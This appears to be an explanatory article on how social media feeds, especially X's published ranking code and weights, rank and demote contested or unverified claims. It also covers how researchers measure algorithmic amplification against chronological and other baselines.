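# How social media feeds amplify contested claims, and why news is hard to separate from debate

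## What is a contested claim, and why do news and debate share one feed?

A feed is the stream of posts a user sees on a social media service such as Facebook, TikTok or X. On most large services, a ranking algorithm selects and orders these posts, mainly by predicting which ones the user will like, share, answer or keep watching. The posts come from newspapers, broadcasters, scientists, politicians, friends and strangers. Some report events, while others argue about questions that nobody can answer yet or whose answer part of the public does not accept.

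Companies, governments and researchers have long disagreed about how feeds should treat disputed posts, partly over words. In public argument, people often use "misinformation", "unproven" and "controversial" interchangeably, but a rule that suits a fabricated story can do damage when a company applies it to an open scientific question.

### Kinds of claim

A contested claim is one that people dispute in public, whether or not the evidence already settles it. One example is the claim that ivermectin, a drug for treating parasites, cures COVID-19. A claim is unsettled when the available evidence is not yet enough to show whether it is true, as with the claim in the first months of 2020 that the new coronavirus spread through the air. A false claim conflicts with evidence that settles the matter. In November 2021, for example, a Canadian website called the Conservative Beaver falsely reported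 that Pfizer's chief executive had been arrested. An unverified claim is one that nobody has checked yet, though somebody could, such as a bystander's post that an explosion has killed ten people, made before police or reporters have arrived. A few phone calls will usually settle an unverified claim, but the evidence needed to settle an unsettled one may take years to emerge.

Accurate but misleading claims are harder to identify because the fault lies in what readers are likely to conclude. In the same month as the invented arrest, the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published a whistleblower's account of careless work at a company that ran three of the 153 sites in Pfizer's vaccine trial. *Viral Suppression*, an essay by a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, describes the response. The story drew more than 3.5 million hits, and opponents of vaccination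 shared it as proof that the whole trial was fraudulent. Facebook labelled it "missing context" after a review by Lead Stories, an outside fact-checking company. The *BMJ* replied furiously that the article contained no errors.

Both sides had a point. The essay's author read the article closely and found no statement that the trial's results were invalid, but also nothing to discourage that conclusion. Lead Stories did not base its case on factual errors; its editor-in-chief thought the journal's reputation made the story more effective when vaccine opponents used it. The Conservative Beaver put a *BMJ* tweet about the whistleblower on its page about the arrest, so an accurate claim lent credibility to a false one. Some health researchers call accurate information in the wrong context "malinformation", according to the review *Defining Misinformation and Related Terms in Health-Related Literature*.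 The two sides here disagreed about the context itself, so the term would not have settled their dispute.

A claim can be contested without being unsettled, because public disputes can continue after the evidence has come in. Trials of ivermectin repeatedly failed to show that it worked against COVID-19, as *Viral Suppression* notes, yet the drug gained a cult following among vaccine sceptics. Papers on ivermectin and on hydroxychloroquine, another drug with the same history, were among the hundred scientific articles that attracted the most online attention in 2021. Far more often, a question is unsettled but not contested, since most open questions in most sciences never start a public dispute. A service can detect disputes from its records of angry replies and rival groups of sharers, but it has no such record of the state of the evidence. Software that finds disputed posts therefore finds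 contested claims, and somebody still has to work out which of them are unsettled.

A post can also become misinformation, or stop being misinformation, without being edited, because some definitions depend on the current evidence. *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, defines misinformation about science as information that asserts or implies claims inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence "at the time". The communication researchers Emily Vraga and Leticia Bode proposed a similar test in 2020, which the research protocol *Health misinformation* quotes. They count information as misinformation if it is incorrect on the best evidence available from relevant experts at that moment.

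Applied strictly, these definitions exclude most discussion of unsettled claims, because there is no settled weight of evidence for it to contradict. They do cover a post that presents an unsettled claim as certain when the evidence plainly does not support certainty. They are much less helpful when experts disagree about which way the evidence points. *Defining Health Misinformation*, a 2026 analysis of how researchers use the term, found that some would then defer to the consensus of experts or institutions, while others warned that such sources are not always reliable. The risk of deferring to them is greatest in an emergency. According to *Attitudes toward free speech, content moderation, and punishment of misinformation spreaders*, politicians and scientists may then present policy recommendations as established science and label dissenters as spreaders of misinformation.

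### Two jobs

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) described social media as a place for both news and debate. The Court struck down a North Carolina law that made it a felony for registered sex offenders to use social networking sites that admit children. The state had prosecuted more than 1,000 people under the law, including Packingham, who had written on Facebook about a good experience in traffic court. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that, for many people, the law closed off "the principal sources for knowing current events" and a place for "speaking and listening in the modern public square". Packingham's post was a small example of both uses, since it reported an event and gave his opinion of it.

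Kennedy began from the principle that the First Amendment entitles everyone to places where they can speak and listen, and then do both again after reflection. The chance to speak and listen again makes these places useful for debating emerging ideas, and it would have little purpose if nobody ever got anything wrong the first time.

The passage describes well what people do on social media, but it is a poor guide to how a ranking algorithm should work. All eight justices who took part agreed that the law was invalid, but Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two others, would not sign Kennedy's opinion. Alito objected to its "undisciplined dicta", meaning remarks that the Court did not need in order to decide the case, according to *Minimalism Mingling with Maximalism* from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The case also concerned a state that shut people out of social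 media altogether, and nobody had asked the Court how a company should order posts.

On the two-jobs view, people learn of events and argue over open questions in the same feed, and one ranking algorithm orders both kinds of post. Unless the service can tell reports from arguments, any ranking change meant for one will also affect the other. Feeds have other uses, including entertainment and advertising, and Kennedy also mentions looking for work. The two-jobs view focuses on news and debate because an argument about a vaccine competes with a news report as an account of the world, often in the same words, while a dance video rarely does.

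Serious debate was once more confined to journals and conferences, but it now also takes place in social media feeds. In the 1940s, the sociologist Robert Merton wrote of science's "organized skepticism", the constant scrutiny of claims by people with recognised standing inside scientific institutions. *Viral Suppression* argues that online access has since moved much of this scrutiny into open forums, where people who would never have opened a journal share its articles and draw their own conclusions. The essay finds conversation on social media contentious rather than constructive, and calls the new scepticism "disorganized".

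### How many people get news this way

The Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 59% of American adults get news from social media at least sometimes, based on a survey of 5,166 adults in late August 2026. From 2020 to 2025, the yearly figure was between 48% and 54% (Atske, 2025). Facebook leads, with 40% of adults regularly getting news there, followed by YouTube (34%), Instagram (23%) and TikTok (20%). Only 10% of adults regularly get news on X, but 57% of X users do, the same proportion as among Facebook users.

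*1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) reports that the share of American adults who regularly get news on TikTok rose from 3% in 2020 to 20% in 2026. Among those under 30 the share is 39%, slightly below its 2025 peak of 43%, and among those over 64 it is 4%. *More than half of US adults use social media to get their news* (Hutchinson, 2026) summarises a separate Pew survey from June in which 58% called social media an important way of getting news, up from 43% in 2022. The share calling it the most important way rose from 5% to 13%.

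The pattern is similar outside the United States. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which averages surveys from 48 markets, finds that 54% of people get news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps. Social and video networks lead for the first time, mainly because the other sources declined. Since 2020, television has lost 13 percentage points and news sites 12, while use of the networks has stayed roughly level, despite a three-point rise in the latest year. The networks are now the main source of news for 30% of people. They are the only source for 12%, double the share in 2020.

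These surveys rely on what people remember and report, and "news from social media" can mean a link to a national newspaper or a stranger's guess. Most people also don't turn to a feed first when something important happens. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in December 2025 where they go first for more information about a breaking story, 36% named a preferred news organisation, 28% a search engine and 19% social media. Many users come across news in their feed and go elsewhere to look into it.

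Far fewer people take part in the debate, at least in public. Tomasik and Shearer (2026) report in *How Do Americans Engage With News Online?* that in a given week 26% of American adults publicly post, share or comment on news online. 45% like or save posts about news, and 56% discuss it or pass it on privately. Private conversations mostly stay out of feeds, but likes, shares and comments are engagement, the recorded actions a ranking algorithm uses to make its predictions. The people who argue in public, and the larger group who like or save posts, therefore help decide what everyone else reads.

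### Reliability and room to be wrong

People who open a feed for news want to be able to rely on it. In the Reuters Institute's surveys, 62% of people worry about fake news, and only 37% trust most news, the lowest since the series began in 2015. 45% prefer news that takes no side, more than twice as many as want news that shares their point of view.

Someone who comes to argue needs something different. Working out an unsettled question involves proposing answers, most of which turn out to be wrong. Suppose that in March 2020 an engineer posted that the coronavirus spread through the air and that official advice should change. The post would have been useful in a debate among people who knew something about aerosols, but a person looking for instructions on how to stay safe would have seen a stranger contradicting the World Health Organization. A rule that ranked posts by their agreement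 with official advice would have pushed it down, and the organisation later changed its message on airborne spread. The same rule would also have pushed down many confident posts about miracle cures, and nearly everyone who missed those would have been better off. Facebook faced this problem over the origin of COVID-19, when it banned posts promoting the lab-leak theory for months and then lifted the ban. Axios, in *Resurgence of "conspiracy theories" humbles misinformation police*, attributed the reversal to the difficulty of telling false information from unverified information.

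The same user can be both a reader and a debater. Someone may check the election results, dispute a neighbour's view of them and return to the results within five minutes, without leaving the feed or telling the service whether they are reading or debating.

Newspapers have long done both jobs too, largely by separating them in the layout. Reports go on the news pages, where reporters and editors check them before printing. Letters and opinion columns go on their own pages, under headings that mark them as argument. Editors still refuse letters they think false or libellous, but they do not expect a letter writer to prove a case as a reporter must, and a reader who finds a wild theory among the letters knows to treat it as the writer's opinion. The separation is imperfect, since news pages contain plenty of judgement and editors choose which letters to print, but it allows one publication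 to apply two standards.

A feed has no separate pages for news and opinion. The *BMJ*'s whistleblower story was a feature by an investigative reporter, in a journal whose articles come mostly from doctors and academics. On Facebook it appeared as a headline and a link, in the same format as posts from people who thought it proved a fraud. Individual accounts also mix news and opinion. Across the markets the Reuters Institute surveys, 27% of people get some news from individual creators who concentrate on news, and audiences rate creators lower for impartiality than for being relatable. Many of these creators report and comment in the same video, so no layout could separate the two.

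Whether this arrangement does harm, and whether anyone could improve it, depends on several factual questions. Do ranking algorithms give contested claims more reach than a feed that shows the newest posts first? If so, does the extra exposure change what people believe? Does arguing in a feed ever help settle an open question, or does it only prolong the dispute? And can a company, a panel of users or a court separate reporting from debate well enough to hold each to its own standard, when a claim may be unsettled in March and settled by December?

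## How does a ranking algorithm decide who sees a post?

X's For You feed is the best documented of the large feeds, because the company has published much of the code behind it. It released a first version in March 2023, when the service was still called Twitter. It released a rebuilt version in January 2026, and on 13 August it added the live feed's numerical settings and the code that filters posts. The August release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, wants outsiders to audit and criticise the code.

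Suppose a chemical plant explodes. In post A, a bystander makes the startling and unchecked claim that the authorities are hiding dozens of deaths. In post B, an engineer carefully explains what such plants store and what investigators will look for. An hour later, a user who follows neither of them opens the For You feed.

### Gathering and filtering

The software first collects candidates, which are posts the feed might show. X (2026), in the overview that came with its May code, describes two main sources. One, called Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. The other, Phoenix, searches the rest of the service. It converts the user's recorded engagement into a list of numbers, converts each post into a similar list, and picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40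 раз*, a Russian news report on the August code release, a system called SimClusters also looks for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Posts A and B would reach this user through one of these searches, or because somebody the user follows reposts them. Phoenix is more likely to find post A for someone who has recently answered posts about accidents or official secrecy.

A set of filters then removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, posts containing muted words, and old posts. Antipov puts the age limit in the August code at 48 hours. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's walk-through of the same code, found different limits for different sources of candidates. None of these filters checks whether a post is accurate.

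According to the walk-through, the algorithm starts with a few thousand candidate posts and scores them to select 50. Of these, 35 appear in the feed. The other 15 are spares, because a check after ranking removes some posts.

### Predicting what the user will do

For each candidate post, the ranking model estimates the probability that the user will take each of many actions. X's May overview lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, quoting, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code, some of them quantities, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

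The 2023 system made its predictions from features that engineers had chosen by hand. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how it gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed, and narrowed them down with a simple statistical model. A neural network then scored the rest using several thousand features that described the user, the author, the post and past engagement.

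In the 2026 version of X's algorithm, a single transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, ranks posts. X adapted it from Grok, the language model from its sister company xAI. The model works from the sequence of posts the user has liked, answered and shared. X says in its overview that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, earlier code openly showed preferences, such as one for Elon Musk's posts, but any such preference would now be inside the trained model, where outsiders could not find it by reading the code.

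The transformer also scores each post using the user's history, without comparing the post to other candidates. X chose this design so that a post's score would not depend on which other posts were in the same batch, and so that the software could store and reuse scores. As a result, the ranking model never compares how well two accounts of the explosion are supported.

X screens content with a separate component called Grox, which it added to the public code in May. Grox uses classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories, to detect spam, identify a post's subject and enforce the company's rules. Its labels can limit where a post appears, as the part on demotion below explains.

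### Adding the predictions into one score

The software combines the predictions for each post into a single number:

S = Σₖ wₖ × pₖ

Here S is the post's score for this user, and k is a kind of action, such as a like or a reply. The term pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take that action, and wₖ is the weight X gives it. The software multiplies each probability by its weight, and Σ means that it adds up the results. Li and Gao point out that pₖ is a forecast, which can be right or wrong, while wₖ is the company's judgement about how much each action should count.

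The 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a note by the agency Foreground Digital, reproduces the fuller list from August 2026. Its main figures match those given by Antipov and in Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026).

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sharing by copying the link | 20.0 |
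| Replying | 5.0 |
| Quoting | 5.0 |
| Sharing by direct message | 5.0 |
| Following the author | 4.0 |
| Sharing through the ordinary share button | 2.0 |
| Reposting | 1.0 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening a link in it | 0.2 |
| Expanding a photo, opening a video, watching a video of at least ten seconds, or clicking on a quoted post | 0.05 each |
| Looking at the post, per second | 0.004 |
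| Visiting the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234.0 |

X kept its old weights for reposts and likes, but a reply now counts ten times as much as a like, down from 27 times. When two people follow each other, however, X raises the weight of replies to each other's original posts from 5 to 20.

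Twitter's 2023 list already included large negative weights, with −74 for muting, blocking or asking to see less, and −369 for a report. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it let people improve their feeds by marking what they did not want.

Each weight in X's ranking code multiplies the probability that this viewer will do something, such as like or report the post. The score doesn't count what other people have already done. After the August release, many users divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. Reports are so rare that they would hardly affect the score without a very large weight. X put their average probability at less than a thousandth of that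 for likes. If the model gives a user a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.004% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report takes away about 0.009.

The weight of 20 for a copied link likewise does not mean that X considers a copied link forty times as good as a like, because the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it.

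X also changes the weights often. Mick, a user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. By then the weight on a like had risen to 0.708.

### Scoring the two posts

Suppose the model predicts that our user will like post A with probability 0.10, repost it with probability 0.04 and reply with probability 0.01. For post B, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. These figures are invented, but a shocking claim plausibly attracts more quick reactions than an explanation does.

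With the 2023 weights, post A scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 1.0 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.225, and post B scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.135 = 0.165. With the August 2026 weights, the reply term falls from 0.135 to 0.05 for both posts, so A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.08.

The gap is 0.06 under both sets of weights because the two posts have the same predicted chance of a reply, so the reply term cancels out. But post A scored 36% more than post B under the old weights, and it scores 75% more under the new ones. This matters because several later steps multiply scores. For example, X reduces the scores of strangers' posts by 25%. If the user followed the engineer, this reduction would apply only to post A. Post A would have scored slightly higher than post B in 2023, at 0.169 to 0.165, and its lead would be larger under the August weights, at 0.105 to 0.08.

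The remaining weights can reverse the order. Suppose the user has a 0.4% chance of copying the link to post B, perhaps to send to a relative near the plant, and a 0.1% chance of copying the link to post A. Suppose the user also has a 0.2% chance of choosing "not interested" for A and a 0.05% chance for B.

| Terms in the sum | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 weights: like, repost, reply | 0.225 | 0.165 |
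| August 2026 weights: like, repost, reply | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| The same, plus copied links | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| The same, plus "not interested" | 0.074 | 0.138 |

Post B now wins by a wide margin because of predictions that are all below half a percent. But A would win if startling claims were the ones that people forward. Swapping the two posts' chances of having their link copied, with everything else unchanged, gives 0.134 for A and 0.078 for B. Viewing time can also change the result. By simple arithmetic, ten extra seconds of predicted viewing add 0.04 to a score, as much as raising the chance of a like by eight percentage points.

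None of the weights measures whether a post is true, how much evidence supports it or whether anyone has checked it. The formula gives all replies the same weight, so an angry correction adds as much to the score of post A as a grateful comment. Some people who think a post is a lie will choose "not interested" or report it, but so will some people who dislike an accurate post. Because the score is a sum, enough predicted likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. Li and Gao regard this as the weak point of the design.

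Adding a term for truth would be difficult even for a company that wanted one. Li and Gao note that no verdict on a new post's claim exists when the post first comes up for recommendation, so they use ratings of the websites that posts link to instead. Those ratings would not help with the bystander or the engineer, because neither links to anything.

### From score to screen

The weighted sum is not quite the final ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces five adjustments that follow it in the August code:

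1. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the software squeezes the score into a narrow band just above zero, so that the post ranks below every post with a positive sum.
2. The software may lift one post by a little-known author to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place, to find out how people respond to it.
3. Each further post by the same author counts for less. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%.
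4. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.
5. A last step trades some score for variety, so that the user does not see a run of near-identical posts.

The fifth adjustment does compare candidates with one another, but only for similarity. If twenty people post the rumour about hidden deaths, it may thin out their posts, as it would twenty careful explanations.

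After the software chooses the top 50 posts, a visibility check can let each one through, put it behind a warning or drop it. The software may then move posts again so that advertisements appear beside suitable material. The user sees 35 posts. A refresh within three minutes can reuse the same stored scores, which is a small drawback for anyone following a breaking story.

### How early engagement brings later reach

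The score doesn't include a running total of likes, yet a post that does well with its first viewers usually goes on to reach more people. One reason is that a repost makes the post a candidate for the reposter's followers. Another is that the model has learned its predictions from past engagement. Antipov reports, from X's comments in the code, that a person's reaction to a post mainly affects what the software recommends to people who behave similarly. So if people like our user have just been liking and sharing post A, the probabilities the model predicts for our user and that post are likely to rise.

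X also has rules that depend on a post's early views and likes. In August, its boost for little-known authors covered those with fewer than 1,000 followers, and posts with fewer than 1,000 views. By December, according to Mick, X had raised the follower limit to 50,000 and narrowed the window to a post's first two hours or 200 views, and early likes helped determine which post to boost. Mick also finds that a post gains another way to reach strangers at its first like and again at its 32nd.

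A simple calculation shows how much these loops can matter. Suppose X shows each post to 100 people at first, each repost brings it to 20 more, and the probability of a repost stays at 0.04 for A and 0.01 for B. The first 100 viewers of post A produce four reposts, which bring 80 new viewers, who bring 64 more, and so on until the total approaches 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 500 people. For post B, the first 100 viewers bring 20 more, who bring four, and the total approaches 125. A small increase in the reach of each repost matters much more for post A. If each repost reached 24 people instead of 20, post A would reach 2,500 people and post B about 132.

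Real posts spread less neatly than this because followers overlap, people tire of a subject, and X discounts reposts. But timing matters a lot for an unverified claim, because most of the reactions that spread post A come in its first hours, when the police may still be counting the casualties. If confirming the number of deaths takes three days and the feed drops posts after about 48 hours, the confirmed number comes too late to change where the post ranked.

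### How demotion works

Demotion means lowering a post's rank so that fewer people see it. The post stays on its author's profile, and anyone with the link can open it.

The simplest way to demote a post is to multiply its score by a number below one, as X already does with posts from strangers. If X did this to disputed claims, the effect would depend on what else was in the feed. With the August scores from likes, reposts and replies alone, post A has 0.14 and post B has 0.08. Multiplying A's score by 0.75 gives 0.105, which keeps it ahead of B, but multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.07, which puts it behind. The order changes only when the multiplier falls below 0.08 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.57. A demoted post may still make the top 35 on a quiet evening but miss it during a big story.

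Demotion usually takes away more viewers than the multiplier alone would, because a post with fewer viewers also gets fewer reposts. Suppose a demotion halves post A's audience at every stage, so that it starts with 50 viewers and each repost reaches ten more. Its total falls from 500 people to about 83, or a sixth. The same demotion would cut post B's total from 125 people to about 56, a little under half. Demoting a fast-spreading post by mistake therefore does more damage than demoting an ordinary one by mistake.

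X can also remove part of the sum. Mick describes labels, introduced in November, for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. Predicted replies add nothing to the score of a post labelled for reply bait, though the public code is missing one switch, so Mick cannot confirm that the change is live. If post A ended with "Why is nobody talking about this?" and got this label, its score would fall from 0.14 to 0.09, still above post B's. X has also built, but not turned on, a 70% cut for strangers' posts that draw more than seven reposts for every 100 likes. Our two posts would draw 40 and 25 reposts per 100 likes, so the cut would apply to both the careful explanation and the rumour.

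A stronger method is to stop recommending the post. X's visibility check applies stricter rules when the viewer does not follow the author, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that apply only to those viewers. One is a spam check deliberately tuned to catch as much as possible, so it also catches some posts that aren't spam. X accepts those mistakes in recommendations to strangers but not in what it shows to followers, who have asked to see the author's posts. The author may be puzzled when the usual people keep responding but new readers stop arriving, which many users call "shadowbanning".

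Most of X's labels concern things like spam, malicious links, violent images, hateful conduct and impersonation. Antipov found one for breaches of the civic integrity rules, which can confine a post to its author's own page, and one for emergencies, which keeps a post out of the feed and puts it behind a warning. The August code also has a filter that removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian electoral law during the country's 2026 elections. X's system can take account of a judgement about a claim through these labels, but not through the score. A person or a classifier has to make that judgement before a label can take effect.

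Until recently, authors could only guess whether X had demoted them. In August the company began testing a tool called Under the Hood, which lets some users download a summary of the labels on their account and posts over the past month. X said in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that it wants people to see for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach".

### Facebook, YouTube and TikTok

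The other large services also gather candidates, predict reactions and rank the results, but none of the three publishes its current weights. Facebook relies more on existing ties. Its parent company, Meta, says the feed mixes posts from people the user is connected to with posts from people they may not yet know, and it publishes lists of the kinds of signal it uses. Public knowledge of the weights comes from leaks. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises a *Washington Post* analysis that used internal documents to trace how the company had changed its weights for emojis, videos and subject matter. From 2017, Facebook gave an emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. In 2020 it cut the angry face's weight to zero.

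YouTube ranks mainly videos, so watch time plays a larger part. Google engineers described a system in 2016 that ranked videos by expected watch time, and another in 2019 that also predicted signs of satisfaction, such as likes, and dissatisfaction, such as dismissing a video. YouTube also surveys some viewers about what they thought of a video, which gives it information that clicks and watch time cannot provide.

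TikTok relies least on whom the user follows. The company said in 2020 that finishing a longer video is a strong signal of interest and that an author's number of followers does not directly affect recommendations. An internal document that *The New York Times* obtained in 2021 described a scoring formula, similar to X's, that adds up predicted likes, comments and playing time. Someone who watches a false claim to the end in disbelief adds to the playing time just as a believer does, and if the viewer leaves no comment, the service has little other evidence of their reaction.

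## Do feeds amplify contested claims, and compared with what?

Amplification is the extra reach a post gets under one ranking algorithm compared with a stated baseline, the alternative feed researchers measure against. The definition needs a baseline because every feed favours some posts over others. X picks 35 posts for a user out of a few thousand, and any way of picking them would leave most unseen. Anyone who says that X amplified the bystander's rumour about hidden deaths at the chemical plant therefore has to say how many people would have seen it under the baseline feed.

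### Measuring extra reach

When Twitter began ranking posts by machine learning in 2016, it left a randomly chosen 1% of its users worldwide on the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, as a baseline and compared it with a sample of 4% of the other users, who had the ranked feed.

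They define the reach of a set of posts as the number of people in a group who encounter at least one of them. A person encounters a post when half of it stays on the screen for half a second. The amplification ratio compares the share of each group that the posts reach:

amplification = (share reached with the ranked feed ÷ share reached with the chronological feed − 1) × 100%

Suppose a country has 10,000 users in the chronological group and 40,000 in the ranked group. On one day, 500 people in the chronological group (5%) and 3,000 in the ranked group (7.5%) see a post by a certain member of parliament. The ratio is 7.5 ÷ 5 − 1, or 50%, so a user with the ranked feed is 50% more likely to see a post by that politician. A ratio of 0% would mean that ranking made no difference to the politician's reach, and 200% would mean that ranking tripled it.

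The measure counts each person once, so a group's amplification can differ from that of its members. Suppose two politicians in the same party each reach 10% of users in the chronological feed and 20% in the ranked feed, an amplification of 100% each. If the same people see both politicians in the chronological feed, but different people see each one in the ranked feed, the party's reach rises from 10% to 40%, an amplification of 300%. If different people see each politician in the chronological feed, but the same people see both in the ranked feed, the party's reach stays at 20% and its amplification is zero.

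Huszár and colleagues followed 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. Only Germany showed no significant difference. When they compared individual politicians, however, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

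Ranking amplified all the parties, some by more than 200%. They could all gain because the ratio measures how many people a party reaches, not its share of the feed. The ranked feed included some posts from accounts the user did not follow, so politicians could reach people beyond their followers. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that, according to the company's internal tests, the ranked feed also keeps people on Twitter for longer, so they see more of almost everything.

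Huszár and colleagues think their amplification figures are probably too low. Users with the chronological feed still saw posts that people they followed had found in ranked feeds and reposted, which made the two groups more alike. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranking changed during the experiment.

Their results on news depended on whose ratings of publishers they used. They analysed the same 100 million or so posts linking to political news with ratings of American outlets from AllSides and from Ad Fontes. With the AllSides ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right slightly more than the left. With the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left was amplified least, at 10.5%.

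### Every baseline is open to dispute

A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, though it looks neutral because building it requires no prediction. A newspaper that posts fifty times a day takes fifty places in its followers' feeds for every one taken by a friend who posts once. A researcher who uses this feed as the baseline will find that ranking "suppresses" newspapers even if it only offsets that advantage.

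Ranking also affects the chronological feed, which audits use as a baseline, by influencing which accounts people follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Posts by conservative accounts would have been 60% more common in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. This estimate comes from a small subsample, but it shows that a ranking algorithm can affect what people see in a chronological feed. An audit that compares the two feeds will therefore miss part of the algorithm's effect.

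Amplification is harder to measure for posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, because a feed of followed accounts contains none to compare them with. In late 2024, such posts made up about half of a typical For You feed on X. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, created test accounts that followed a politically balanced set of outlets and candidates, and used X's recommendations to those accounts as the baseline, so the baseline also depends on X's ranking algorithm.

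| Baseline | What a comparison can show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | What changes when a user switches feeds | Favours frequent posters; past ranking has influenced whom people follow |
| All recent posts from followed accounts | Which of these posts the algorithm favours | Leaves out strangers |
| Feed of a politically balanced test account | How recommendations vary with political leaning | The same algorithm ranks the baseline |
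| Posts that users say they want | How far reactions differ from wishes | Depends on survey answers |
| Another scoring formula, in a simulation | The effect of one part of the algorithm | Depends on how closely the simulation matches the service |

None of these baselines is the true amount of attention a post deserves. A study can still clearly measure amplification against its own baseline, and two careful studies with different baselines can disagree without either being wrong.

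### What people spread and what ranking spreads

The best-known evidence that falsehoods spread easily does not compare feeds. In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced about 126,000 stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, using verdicts from six fact-checking organisations. Users were 70% more likely to repost a false story than a true one. False stories also produced larger and deeper cascades, where a cascade is an original post and all the reposts that descend from it.

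Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021, comparing true and false cascades of the same size, and most of the differences in shape disappeared. False stories seemed to spread in the same way as true ones, except that people who saw them were somewhat more likely to pass them on. This made their cascades larger, and larger cascades tend to be deeper. Twitter did not begin ranking its main feed until 2016, so users spread most of these stories without much help from a ranking algorithm. People's own choices about what to share are therefore enough to give false stories an advantage, though this does not show how much ranking has added since.

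When a service ranks posts by engagement, it is very hard to tell how much a post spread because of the algorithm and how much because people wanted to share it. If a rumour collects 1,000 reposts, the algorithm may have shown it to more people, or the people who saw it may have been keener to share it. Dividing reposts by views does not separate these causes, because the algorithm shows posts to people predicted to react. A high repost rate may therefore reflect the post's appeal or the choice of audience.

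D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small version of this loop in a controlled experiment. Participants saw a ranked list of news articles, clicked on one, and could then highlight it, much as they might like or share a post. Every click raised an article's popularity, and a highlight could add a bonus. People with more extreme views highlighted more readily. When the list rewarded highlights heavily and gave left, centre and right participants separate rankings, articles popular with extreme readers rose, and more moderate readers then clicked on them too. The comparison list did neither, so the experiment shows only the combined effect of the reward and the separate rankings. The researchers used simulations to study each on its own.

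### What the audits of X found

An audit compares what a service shows its users with a baseline, usually without the company's help. The audits below used data from 2023 and 2024, so they predate the new ranking model in the version X released in January 2026. Most recruited Americans or simulated American users, and several took place close to an election.

**Anger and hostility.** In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets of posts, mixed in random order.

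Posts in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings usually spread). For political posts alone, the difference was 0.75. Ranked posts were also more partisan and more hostile towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and readers said these posts left them feeling worse about their political opponents. Because the chronological feed showed posts from accounts the same people had chosen to follow, the difference cannot be due only to angry people following angry accounts.

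Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, reached a similar result with artificial users. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, using the language model GPT-4o to control each one. They created 14 personas from census and survey data, each with an age, a home city and political views, and assigned 80 accounts to each persona. The model read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Each account split its time equally between the ranked and chronological feeds.

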